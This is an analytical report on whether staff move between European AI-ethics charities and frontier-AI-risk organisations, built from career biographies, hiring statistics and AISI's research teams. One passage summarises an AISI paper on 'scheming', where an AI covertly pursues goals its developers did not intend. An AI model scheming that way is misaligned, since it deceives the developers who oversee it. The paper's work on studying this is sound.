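# Staff crossover between AI ethics and frontier-risk organisations in Europe

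## What are the two kinds of organisation, and what counts as crossover?

Non-profit organisations do much of the research and advocacy around European AI policy. They answer government consultations, brief legislators, sit on committees that write technical standards, and publish studies that officials and journalists use. Some work mainly on harms that AI systems do to people now, such as welfare software that wrongly flags families for fraud. Others work mainly on extreme risks from the most capable systems, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Both groups want the attention of the same officials, and they draw on different research traditions, whose researchers have often been on bad terms.

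It is harder to establish whether people also move between the two groups as employees. Nobody seems to have published a count of such moves, so the evidence has to come from career records, job adverts, co-authorship studies, and records of joint work.

### The two traditions

AI ethics is the tradition that studies and contests harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. AI safety is the tradition that studies how highly capable AI systems could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Much of its policy work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A harms-focused organisation is a non-profit that works mainly on present harms of AI, and a frontier-risk organisation is one that works mainly on extreme risks from the most capable systems.

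The two groups study different subjects, so they use different methods. Researchers of present harms can usually examine a system, the agency or company that runs it, and accounts from the people it affected. Researchers of extreme risks mostly have to reason about events that have not happened. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue against waiting for such events because, although older high-risk industries learned from their accidents, some AI accidents could be irreversible or global.

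Their answer is for a developer to choose in advance a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and a measurable level of protection to go with it. If a model shows that sign, the protection must be in place, and a developer that cannot provide it should pause. Someone who has spent three years interviewing benefit claimants and someone who has spent three years drafting such thresholds may both give their job as "AI policy", but an employer would not find them interchangeable.

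### Four employers

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with eight partners, including the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and the trade body techUK. The institute's *Strategy 2025–28* gives its mission as ensuring that data and AI work for people and society. The institute has worked on subjects including biometrics, COVID-19 contact tracing and the EU AI Act. The strategy does not give the number of staff.

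The institute works from London and Brussels. Connor Dunlop, then its European policy lead, described a typical example of its work in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*, which dates from the months after the AI Act deal of December 2023. The example was his paper with Merlin Stein on what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration, including outside evaluation throughout a product's life and ways to narrow the knowledge gap between companies and regulators.

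Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig founded AlgorithmWatch, probably in about 2016 or 2017. Its early page about them gives no founding year, but Spielkamp mentions the "first seven years" in its notice of Matzat's departure, which dates from 2023 or later.

AlgorithmWatch calls itself a human rights organisation and works from Berlin and Zurich. Its mission, set out in *Vision, Mission & Values*, is for algorithmic systems to benefit "the many, not the few", and its methods include publicly calling out misuse and campaigning for accountability. It also has strong ties to journalism. Matzat was a data journalist, Spielkamp has a degree in journalism, and the staff list in *Media resources* includes a head of journalism as well as heads of policy, campaigns and technical research. In March 2026 the list had 27 names, four of them on parental leave.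 The organisation's best-known output is *Automating Society*, a series of reports on automated decision-making that Spielkamp edits.

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who had both worked at the UK's Department for International Development, founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). CLTR's *About* page says this was "five years ago", but the page is undated. CLTR probably began around 2020, because the two founders were still the whole team when it announced its first two hires and a plan to reach six people by the summer of 2022.

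CLTR is a think tank in Whitehall, London's government district. Its mission is to transform global resilience to extreme risks, which it defines as high-impact threats with global reach. AI is only part of this mission. CLTR's *Our Team*, in a copy from May 2024, lists eleven staff, three with AI policy titles and two with biosecurity titles, though CLTR may have grown in the more than two years since. The founders wrote an early report on extreme risks with nine other people. *Angus Mercer*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, lists the nine. Two of them, Jess Whittlestone and Cassidy Nelson, appear on the 2024 staff list as heads of AI policy and biosecurity policy.

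SaferAI is the youngest of the four. Siméon Campos, who had earlier co-founded the French training organisation EffiSciences, started it in 2023. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes it as France-based. SaferAI aims to make AI development safer through better risk management, and works on standards, risk models and ratings of AI companies.

Stelling and colleagues, for example, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will handle catastrophic risks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

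Six people signed that study under SaferAI's name, but that is not a count of its current staff. According to a grant assessment on Manifund, a funding platform, many of the team are junior, and the experienced ones mostly come from the neighbouring fields of aviation engineering, corporate risk management and labour policy at the OECD.

### The quarrel of 2023

The two traditions had grievances against each other well before most newspaper readers had heard of either. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, made the dispute public. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, although its critics say it was released on 28 March. Within days it had more than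 2,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and it later passed 31,000.

The letter's citations included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They wrote that harms from AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, co-author Margaret Mitchell complained that nobody had said what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. She added that ignoring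 active harms was a privilege that some people did not have.

So the argument was partly about attention and partly about where the danger lies. The letter attributed the danger to the growing power of AI systems, which a halt to training would address. The critics were concerned with how companies and agencies use existing systems, all of which would keep running during a halt. In the same statement, the critics at DAIR still agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed two years before. They objected that talk of hypothetical catastrophe drowned these out.

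The exchange is good evidence of how the two traditions talk about each other, but both institutes are American, so it is poor evidence of how a think tank in London or Berlin assesses job applications.

### Is the two-camp picture too simple?

In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the division between the AI ethics and frontier-risk communities a false binary. They argue that the two communities overlap, that there is a good deal of goodwill between them, and that the range of opinion about AI is wider than two positions can represent. They accept that the quarrel exists and describe the complaints on each side, drawing heavily on press articles, blogs and social media.

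They also draw on political science to explain why this matters. When people sort themselves into groups that disagree about everything, each group finds it easier to stereotype the other, and conflict escalates. When sorting is weak, more people openly say that the other side is right about something. Bristow and colleagues call these people "surprising validators". Their five remedies don't include hiring across the divide. The closest is a proposal for institutions that work on both concerns, with a separate team for each, where a person could presumably change subject without changing employer.

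Evidence from the four organisations partly supports them. CLTR says it is inspired by some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and by social justice, meaning concern for the victims of extreme events. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes an AI remit that includes unethical uses of AI and its effects on the economy and society. The introduction to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists both biased outputs that widen inequality and offensive hacking as safety risks.

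On the other side, Dunlop told the European AI & Society Fund that he welcomed the UK's new AI Safety Institute (a government body renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in February 2025), but was waiting to see how it would work. He also wanted the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models to be binding, because of the scale of harm the largest models could do. SaferAI took part in work on the same code.

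The philosopher Huw Price was an early link between the two kinds of organisation. He helped set up CSER in 2012 (CSER, *About us*) and was one of the first board members of the Ada Lovelace Institute (ITPro, *Ada Lovelace Institute appoints first board members*).

The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the most explicit account of where it stands. In the opening note to its 2025–28 strategy, its director, Gaia Marcus, describes several stories that people tell about AI. In one, a future of AI companions and automated drudgery is a fair return for deep surveillance. In another, AI is an existential threat that overshadows all current harm. In a third, AI is at best a clever novelty and at worst a source of harm that falls hardest on people who are already disadvantaged. Marcus writes that each story will prove incomplete if taken alone. The institute thus declines to join either camp, though most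 outsiders would place it in the AI ethics one.

The rest of the document is less balanced. Of the four objectives, one is about what the public wants from AI, one about its use in public services, one about incentives for managing AI risks and one about the redistribution of power. The third could include frontier AI, since it covers advanced assistants, systems that act on their own and disruption of the labour market. But the Ada Lovelace Institute lists eight obstacles to its mission, from concentrated market power to declining trust in institutions, and none is about AI-made weapons or systems that escape human control. "Harms-focused" still seems a fair label for the institute's main work. It would be a poor guide to an individual employee's beliefs, as would "frontier-risk" at CLTR or SaferAI.

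### Four kinds of crossover

Contact between the two kinds of organisation can take several forms, and they are easy to lump together.

| Kind | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct move | A person leaves a job in one kind of organisation for a job in the other, with no employer in between | A policy officer at a harms-focused charity joins a frontier-risk think tank the next month |
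| Indirect move | A person passes from one kind to the other through a third employer | The same officer spends two years in a ministry first |
| Short engagement | A person does a fellowship, secondment or commissioned piece for the other side without joining its staff | The officer writes one paid report for the think tank and stays at the charity |
| Joint work | People from both sides produce something together, and everyone keeps their employer | The charity and the think tank sign the same letter to a minister |

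Board seats such as Price's belong with joint work, since a board member does not take a job.

A direct move between the two kinds of organisation is the most informative form of crossover because the employer and the candidate each take a risk. The employer commits a salary to someone who trained on the other side, presumably over other applicants, and the candidate accepts that former colleagues might disapprove. Signatories to a joint letter only have to agree on one text, which they can do even if each privately thinks the other's staff are not worth hiring.

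Indirect moves are hard to interpret because a career record shows the sequence of jobs but not the reasons for each hire. If a researcher goes from a harms-focused charity to AISI and then to a frontier-risk organisation, the last employer may have valued the charity experience, or may have hired the researcher for their government experience and hardly considered the charity work. Short engagements show that one side wanted the other's knowledge for a particular task, but they involve only a small, temporary commitment and often don't appear on staff pages.

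The kind of post also matters. Someone who moves from fundraising at AlgorithmWatch to operations at CLTR has made a direct move by the definition, but takes little of either tradition with them. A move into CLTR's biosecurity team would be little evidence of crossover in AI. By job title, nine of the 27 people on AlgorithmWatch's list work in policy or research, and three of the eleven on CLTR's 2024 list work on AI policy. Both groups are very small, which limits what an absence of moves can prove.

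As a made-up example, suppose a frontier-risk organisation fills three policy posts a year, and each has a one in ten chance of going to someone from an AI ethics organisation. Even with no prejudice against such candidates, it would have about a 39% chance (0.9 to the ninth power) of hiring none of them in three years. Crossover is also hard to trace because staff pages rarely record where leavers went. According to a footnote in the SaferAI ratings study, its first author, Lily Stelling, did the work "while at SaferAI". This shows that she has since left, but the footnote doesn't name her next employer.

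## Has anyone moved directly between them?

Published biographies give an earlier employer for 33 current and former staff of the four organisations, and none of the 33 came directly from the other side. The sample is small, and 20 of the 33 work or worked at AlgorithmWatch, so it could have missed a few direct moves. Three careers come close to a direct move.

This section relies on biographies because studies of the divide don't track people between employers. Earlier work compared the two traditions through their publications. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, but they asked about research methods, in particular why so few people in the field run studies with human participants, and not about past jobs. Their sample also contains few people from organisations like these four.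 About 71% of those surveyed worked in academia, and only two of the 17 interviewees worked for non-profits, one of them in Europe.

*AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* covers over four million postings for AI-related jobs between 2018 and 2023. Postings show which skills employers wanted, but not whom they hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and with people who run or recruit for its organisations. Two interviewees independently wanted a public overview of the skills that AI safety organisations have and lack. Such an overview would show moves from AI ethics only if it included former employers.

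### A count from published biographies

The table below covers people whose biographies name an earlier employer or make clear what kind it was. A person with several earlier jobs counts once in each column that applies, so the columns add up to more than the number of people. The method doesn't use the order of jobs, which many biographies leave unclear, so it would catch indirect moves as well as direct ones.

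"Government" includes parliaments and intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD. "Other" includes the media, charities, think tanks, political parties and freelance work. The table leaves out fellowships and research affiliations because they are short engagements rather than jobs. The count dates from October 2026, but the biographies it is based on are older.

| Organisation and date of biographies | Staff listed | With an earlier employer | Harms-focused | Frontier-risk | Government | University | Industry | Other |
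|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch, on the staff list of March 2026 | 27 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| AlgorithmWatch, former staff, 2019 onwards | no full list | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2020 to 2024 or undated | no full list | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| CLTR, on the staff list of May 2024 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SaferAI, 2024 onwards or undated | no full list | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
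| Total | | 33 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 3 | 8 | 22 |

The two most important columns are empty for all four organisations. On this count, AlgorithmWatch has no recruits from frontier-risk organisations, but it has none from other harms-focused organisations either. CLTR and SaferAI likewise have none from other frontier-risk organisations. All four mostly hire from much larger sectors, such as government and the wider charity world. The lack of crossover is therefore not proof of hostility, since an employer that rarely hires from its own small field is unlikely to hire often from a rival one.

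Some of the zeros result from strict definitions. Jess Whittlestone, one of CLTR's first two hires in December 2021, came from two Cambridge research centres, one of which studies existential risk. The table counts her under universities, though she effectively stayed within the same tradition. Malcolm Murray, SaferAI's head of research, worked at the research and advisory company Gartner from 2015 to 2023, according to his entry in The Org, a commercial directory. He then spent a year as a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. GovAI lists both him and Whittlestone among its affiliates.

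Two fellows, whom the table also leaves out, have similar backgrounds. Richard Moulange, a fellow at CLTR who works on AI and biosecurity, was previously a summer fellow at GovAI, according to the fellowship programme ERA. Alejandro Tlaie joined SaferAI on a Talos fellowship after ten years of research, including two postdoctoral posts, according to the Tech Policy Press page *Alejandro Tlaie*. So frontier-risk organisations recruit from their own circle, but often through universities and fellowships.

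The Ada Lovelace Institute recruits from other kinds of organisation. Its director, Gaia Marcus, held several civil service posts, the last in a government unit for spatial data (IGC's *Gaia Marcus*). Connor Dunlop worked on the AI Act in EU public affairs, and before that at the UN Refugee Agency and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (OECD's *Connor Dunlop*). Matt Davies came from the Open Data Institute and had advised Labour Party politicians. Lara Groves is a former technology policy consultant with experience in think tanks, political parties and advocacy groups (Aspen Digital's *Lara Groves*).

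Two older biographies, from MyData and MIT Technology Review, add Aidan Peppin, who came from the health charity Wellcome, and Francine Bennett, who came from the biotech company Healx. The table omits Mavis Machirori, who had worked on genomics and health data, because Genomics England's *Dr Mavis Machirori* names no employer. It also omits a former research assistant who joined the Ada Lovelace Institute straight from a master's degree in AI.

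### Who has worked for AlgorithmWatch?

AlgorithmWatch has the longest public record of the four because it has published welcome notices and staff biographies for years. These give earlier employers for 20 people. Nine of them are on the March 2026 list, and the other eleven are no longer on it.

Of the nine, Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, the head of policy, had worked on surveillance and the oversight of intelligence services at the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. Angela Müller, who runs the Swiss branch, had worked for universities, a think tank and the Swiss foreign ministry. Estelle Pannatier had also worked for the foreign ministry, as well as for Swiss broadcasting and smartvote, an online service that advises voters. Nina Galla had worked on AI in the German parliament for more than five years, and Ingrid Woods had worked for the European Commission and civic technology groups.

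Others came from the press. Nicolas Kayser-Bril co-founded a data journalism company, and Moira Daviet worked on documentary films and web reporting. Fabio Chiusi was a technology reporter for a decade before doing research for Tactical Tech and for Polis at the London School of Economics. He also worked in the Italian parliament. The ninth, Oliver Marsh, is one of the near cases described below.

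The former staff are just as varied. Nikolett Aszodi came closest to a move within the AI ethics tradition, since she had studied how automated decisions affect fundamental rights at the Civil Liberties Union for Europe. The same welcome notice lists Sarah Michot, who had worked at Human Rights Watch; Lukas Hondrich, who had built machine learning systems in the technology industry; and Tobias Urech, who had helped run a Swiss referendum campaign against discrimination.

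Friederike Reinhold had been a humanitarian policy adviser at the German foreign office and had worked in Iran and Afghanistan. Bettina Dürr came from Switzerland's economics ministry. Eva Lejla Podgoršek came from a scientific publisher and had previously been at the European Commission. Mackenzie Nelson came from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, and Anna Lena Schiller came from her own design consultancy. Two members of an AlgorithmWatch project team had backgrounds in a start-up and in open-data software.

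Departures from AlgorithmWatch are harder to follow. Only one former colleague's later job is on record: Justin Casimir Braun, who had worked with AlgorithmWatch, became a data reporter at the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (Lighthouse Reports, *Justin Casimir Braun*). Anyone who had left for CLTR or SaferAI might appear in those organisations' biographies, but none of the seven in the table mentions AlgorithmWatch.

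### Three near cases

Tommy Shaffer Shane has come closest to moving directly between the two kinds of organisation. He was head of policy at First Draft, a non-profit that worked against disinformation, where his partners included the World Health Organization, Google and the Partnership on AI. He then joined the UK government, where he led the development of a £10 million platform that used AI models to analyse disinformation online. From there he went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) as an AI policy manager. These details come from CLTR's staff biography, *Tommy Shaffer Shane*.

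The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, lists him as a member of a forum on AI. According to its biography of him, *Tommy Shaffer Shane*, he worked in government at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where his job included assessing the "epistemic risks" of frontier AI, roughly the ways AI could damage people's ability to find out what is true. He has since become a senior policy manager at CLTR and leads the AI policy unit's work on extreme risks.

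This is an indirect move if First Draft counts as a harms-focused organisation. Disinformation harms people now, but First Draft's main subject was not AI, so on a strict reading it does not count. He seems to have changed subject while working in government, and he had already worked on frontier AI when CLTR hired him. It is unclear from his record how much his years at First Draft counted in his favour. He still studies actual harm through his doctoral research at King's College London, which is about AI incidents and how to monitor and act on them.

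Oliver Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of technical research, has a similar background to Shaffer Shane's but works in AI ethics. In AlgorithmWatch's *New audits for the greatest benefits possible*, he recalls helping to set up a counter-disinformation unit in 10 Downing Street after a doctorate on reason and emotion online. He also analysed online harms for CASM Technology, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and Demos, according to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Dr. Oliver Marsh (he/him)*. None of these was a frontier-risk organisation, so Marsh did not cross over. But his career and Shaffer Shane's suggest that a background in British disinformation policy can qualify someone for a job in either AI ethics or frontier risk.

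Chloé Touzet's path to SaferAI was shorter. She spent five years as a policy researcher at the OECD, according to her biography from RUSI, a British defence think tank (*Chloe Touzet*). She worked in the directorate for employment, labour and social affairs, and *Chloe Touzet*, from the Austrian conference European Forum Alpbach, gives her subject as "labor, AI and inequalities". For her Oxford doctorate, she studied why governments use particular tax instruments to help people on low incomes, and how this changes what recipients and taxpayers want. As head of policy at SaferAI, she encourages policymakers in France and elsewhere to promote risk management for general-purpose AI (OECD's *Chloé Touzet*).

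She appears to have gone straight from the OECD to SaferAI, but the OECD is an intergovernmental body, so this was not a direct move between the two kinds of organisation. It was not an indirect move either, since none of her three biographies lists a harms-focused non-profit. She had, however, spent years studying the effect of AI on workers and inequality, a standard concern of AI ethics, and SaferAI gave her a senior post. That suggests some openness on SaferAI's part, though it may have cared more about her knowledge of policymaking than about her subject.

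Jamie Bernardi went in the other direction, but only for a short engagement. He co-founded BlueDot Impact, an education charity, and designed and ran its AI Safety Fundamentals course. He then held fellowships at GovAI, in early 2024, and at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. At GovAI he co-wrote a paper on how societies can adapt to advanced AI. IAPS's page *Jamie Bernardi* covers these years. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes him as an independent researcher and features one piece by him, on AI companions.

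Bernardi has very strong credentials on the frontier-risk side, since many professionals first learned about the subject through his course. The Ada Lovelace Institute evidently did not object to this background, and it describes the course with approval. But he wrote the article while working independently, so he did not have to leave a frontier-risk employer to do it.

| Person | Route | Kind of crossover |
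|---|---|---|
| Tommy Shaffer Shane | First Draft, UK government, CLTR | Indirect move, if First Draft counts as harms-focused |
| Chloé Touzet | OECD, SaferAI | None by the strict definition, but she brought expertise in a subject close to AI ethics |
| Jamie Bernardi | BlueDot Impact, fellowships, then one piece for the Ada Lovelace Institute | Short engagement |

The two people who changed jobs both moved towards frontier risk. None of the 26 people in the table from AlgorithmWatch and the Ada Lovelace Institute had even a loosely comparable job in the other field. The table cannot show whether frontier-risk organisations are more open to outsiders, because its frontier-risk side contains only four people once the three founders are excluded. Two of those four, Shaffer Shane and Touzet, are among the most visible policy staff on that side and attract attention because they are unusual.

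A move in the United States came closer to being direct. Abra Ganz was a researcher at Yale University's Digital Ethics Center before she joined CARMA, an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, where she leads a team on competition between states and companies. Her move also falls outside the strict definition, because the Digital Ethics Center is part of a university.

### What small numbers allow

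Suppose that every person AlgorithmWatch hired had the same probability, p, of coming directly from a frontier-risk organisation, and that one hire had no effect on the next. The probability of finding no such person among n hires is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that the evidence can tolerate, set this expression equal to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For AlgorithmWatch's 20 people, 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.86, so p is about 14%. If nearly one hire in seven came from a frontier-risk organisation, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 20. The 14% is a 95% upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero.

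The bound rises quickly as the group shrinks. Twelve of the 20 had policy or research jobs at AlgorithmWatch, the jobs where intellectual tradition matters most, and the bound for them is 22%. For the four people whom CLTR and SaferAI hired, not counting founders, it is 53%. Even if half of all frontier-risk hires came directly from harms-focused organisations, four biographies might show none. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 biographies with no direct moves, and bringing it below 1% would take 299, about eleven times the number of people on AlgorithmWatch's current list.

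Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because hires are not fully independent. A manager who likes one former civil servant may look for another, and staff recommend people they know, so 20 such hires provide less information than 20 independent ones would. The biographies are also not a random sample, since senior staff and people who speak in public are more likely to have detailed ones.

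Whether zero is surprising also depends on who applies. Call an employer indifferent if it chooses among qualified applicants without caring which side they come from. The expected number of direct moves is then the number of hires multiplied by the other side's share of the qualified applicants. For 20 hires:

| Other side's share of qualified applicants | Expected direct moves | Chance of none |
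|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 10% | 2 | 12% |
| 20% | 4 | 1% |

Twenty hires without a direct move would be strong evidence that something was wrong if a fifth of the applicants came from the other field, but the normal result if one in a hundred did. None of the four organisations seems to publish its applicants' former employers, though what is known about the size of applicant pools suggests that the share is in the range shown at the top of the table.

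One organisation interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said it had received 670 applications for a single post. If all nine people in policy and research at AlgorithmWatch had applied, they would have made up 1.3% of the applicants. An employer that filled 20 posts at random from pools like this would expect to hire about 0.3 people from AlgorithmWatch, with a 76% chance of hiring none.

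That calculation treats all 670 applicants as equally qualified, which they surely weren't. Another recruiter in the same article routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. If one of 20 came from AI ethics, the share would be 5%, and 20 hires would produce one direct move on average. Neither employer's name is public, and a policy job in London or Paris might attract a smaller and more specialised field. But harms-focused organisations employ few people, and their staff would be competing with applicants from ministries, universities and newsrooms, so their share would get close to 20% only in a very unusual pool.

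However, even an employer with no preference about applicants' backgrounds will hire nobody from harms-focused organisations if people there dislike the idea of working on extreme risks so much that they never apply. The count cannot distinguish this reluctance from prejudice among employers, or either from the effect of both groups being small.

### What the biographies leave out

Biographies omit jobs, sometimes relevant ones. CNAS's biography of Shaffer Shane leaves out First Draft, so someone who read only that version would take him for an ordinary recruit from government. Touzet's biographies from RUSI and the OECD do not mention that her work at the OECD involved AI. The biography of Matt Davies from the AI Now Institute, an American research body, includes a research project at the innovation foundation Nesta, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Matt Davies* leaves out. People shorten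 their biographies to suit the audience, and someone who had worked for the other side of a bitter argument might have a particular reason to leave that job out, although nothing suggests that any of these three had that motive.

The count also has no earlier employer for 18 of the 27 people on AlgorithmWatch's current list, including four of the nine in policy and research, or for seven of the eleven at CLTR. If even one of these people at AlgorithmWatch once held a frontier-risk job, or one of those at CLTR a harms-focused job, that could overturn the finding that nobody has made a direct move.

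Organisations soon remove former staff from their team pages. None of AlgorithmWatch's eleven former staff is on its March 2026 list, and their careers can be traced only through old notices and project pages that are still online. Someone who moved from AlgorithmWatch to CLTR in 2022 and left a year later would be on neither organisation's list. Fellows are also easy to miss. Moulange is not on CLTR's May 2024 list, although he may have arrived later.

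Finally, readers cannot infer people's beliefs from where they work. Kayser-Bril's article for AlgorithmWatch, titled "How 'existential risk' became the AI industry's most successful strategy", leaves little doubt about his view, but his colleagues may not all share it. Heidy Khlaaf works with the AI Now Institute, which many people would firmly class as an AI ethics organisation. But according to the institute's page *Heidy Khlaaf*, she is an engineer who has audited the safety of nuclear plants, led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex, and run cyber evaluations for the launch of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

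## Do the two groups meet in government institutes, universities and fellowships?

The two groups meet at AISI. It has employed a former associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute and a co-founder of GovAI, and part of its research is on harms that people on either side would recognise. But an indirect move is complete only when someone leaves for the other side, and Tommy Shaffer Shane of CLTR is the only person on record who may have done that. With one debatable indirect move and no direct ones, it is too early to say that indirect moves are more common.

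### From the Ada Lovelace Institute to AISI

Andrew Strait has the clearest record. He started in industry, developing and applying rules on hate speech, terrorist content and child safety at Google and managing internal AI ethics initiatives at DeepMind. He then became an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, responsible for work on emerging technology and industry practice. In May 2024 he published a piece there on the role AISI should play in British AI governance. The latest report on his institute page came out at the end of October 2024.

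By July 2025 Strait was at AISI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) lists him as one of twelve authors, all affiliated with AISI. So he probably moved between autumn 2024 and summer 2025. The author list has no job titles, so it doesn't show what AISI hired him to do.

The paper is about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some AI safety researchers believe that current models already do this. Summerfield and colleagues compare these researchers' studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied on anecdotes and saw human abilities in their animals. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues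 want researchers who study scheming to use proper control conditions and state in advance what would count as evidence. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

Someone from AI ethics could easily agree with the criticism, and someone from AI safety could easily agree with the motive. But the paper doesn't attribute views to individual authors, so it doesn't show what Strait thinks about extreme risks.

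Elliot Jones, a senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, may have followed Strait to the AI Security Institute (AISI). The only evidence is copies of social-media profiles, which are not reliable enough to settle it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) names more than 60 contributors but lists neither Jones nor Strait, so Jones's absence proves little. Jones would have been a plausible recruit, because the Ada Lovelace Institute features his work on evaluating foundation models (large models that serve many purposes), which is AISI's main business.

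The contributors include Merlin Stein, who wrote the paper on the US Food and Drug Administration with Connor Dunlop, and Jamie Bernardi, the co-founder of BlueDot Impact who wrote about AI companions for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Both had worked with a harms-focused organisation, but neither appears to have joined its staff. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, also contributed. According to GovAI's page *Jade Leung*, she helped to found and lead GovAI and was governance lead at OpenAI.

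These few people are a small part of the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our Research Agenda*, published by AISI, describes its recruits as technical experts from leading companies and university laboratories, whose backgrounds include cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences. Xander Davies, for example, is a computer scientist who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco and leads a team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Most of AISI's staff probably belonged to neither group of non-profits before they arrived.

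### Why would AISI want people who study present harms?

AISI's Societal Resilience team monitors how people and organisations use frontier AI, and assesses the risks for the government. In the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, which dates from July 2025, the team sets out three tests for choosing its subjects. Current or near-term frontier AI must make the risk possible, the harm must be serious, and the team must have a realistic chance of tracking and reducing it. Four subjects came first:

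- critical overreliance, where failures could follow if operators of energy grids or supply chains depend too much on AI;
- emotional dependence on human-like systems such as AI companions, especially among young and vulnerable people;
- fraud and other crime that AI makes easier;
- instability in financial markets as AI agents make more of the decisions.

The second and third are already happening, and people in harms-focused organisations could work on them without changing their idea of what a harm is. The team is also interested in the labour market, education, healthcare and justice. Its methods come partly from the social sciences. It studies who uses AI and for what, which groups are most vulnerable, and whether a safeguard works in practice. Someone who has studied how a benefits agency uses its software would find this work familiar. Threat modelling, which means working out step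 by step how an attack or failure could happen, is closer to AI safety.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) shows how the team monitors deployment. Stein examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. He sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The third group's share of use rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months. Stein then used financial transactions to show how a regulator could watch for risks by tracking agents' tools as well as what a model writes. AISI files the study under Societal Resilience.

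In its 2025 trends report, AISI also found that over a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Bernardi's article for the Ada Lovelace Institute covers a similar subject.

Strait's experience with child safety rules at Google would suit another part of the work. The AI Security Institute's job advert *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* describes Societal Resilience as a multidisciplinary team, but the job is to find technical ways of preventing AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. These harms affect people now, but the technologies listed in the advert include the programming language Python and the machine-learning library PyTorch. A policy researcher from AlgorithmWatch or the Ada Lovelace Institute might care a great deal about the problem but be unable to do the job.

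The restriction to frontier AI would also make it easier for people who have studied AI companions or online manipulation to get in than for specialists in older automated decision systems. Some of the best-known cases in AI ethics concern fairly simple software, such as a scoring system that wrongly selects families for fraud investigations. Such a system would fail the team's first test, however badly it treated people, unless an agency replaced it with a frontier model.

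The team also recruits people who have worked on frontier AI elsewhere in government. Rebecca Anselmetti, one of Strait's co-authors on scheming, is a research strategy manager who works on societal resilience. She previously worked on frontier AI policy at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, including the safety commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Rebecca Anselmetti*, the source for these details, also mentions her strong interest in AI's effects on society.

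### Did the renaming narrow the route?

Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would study. It also announces a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

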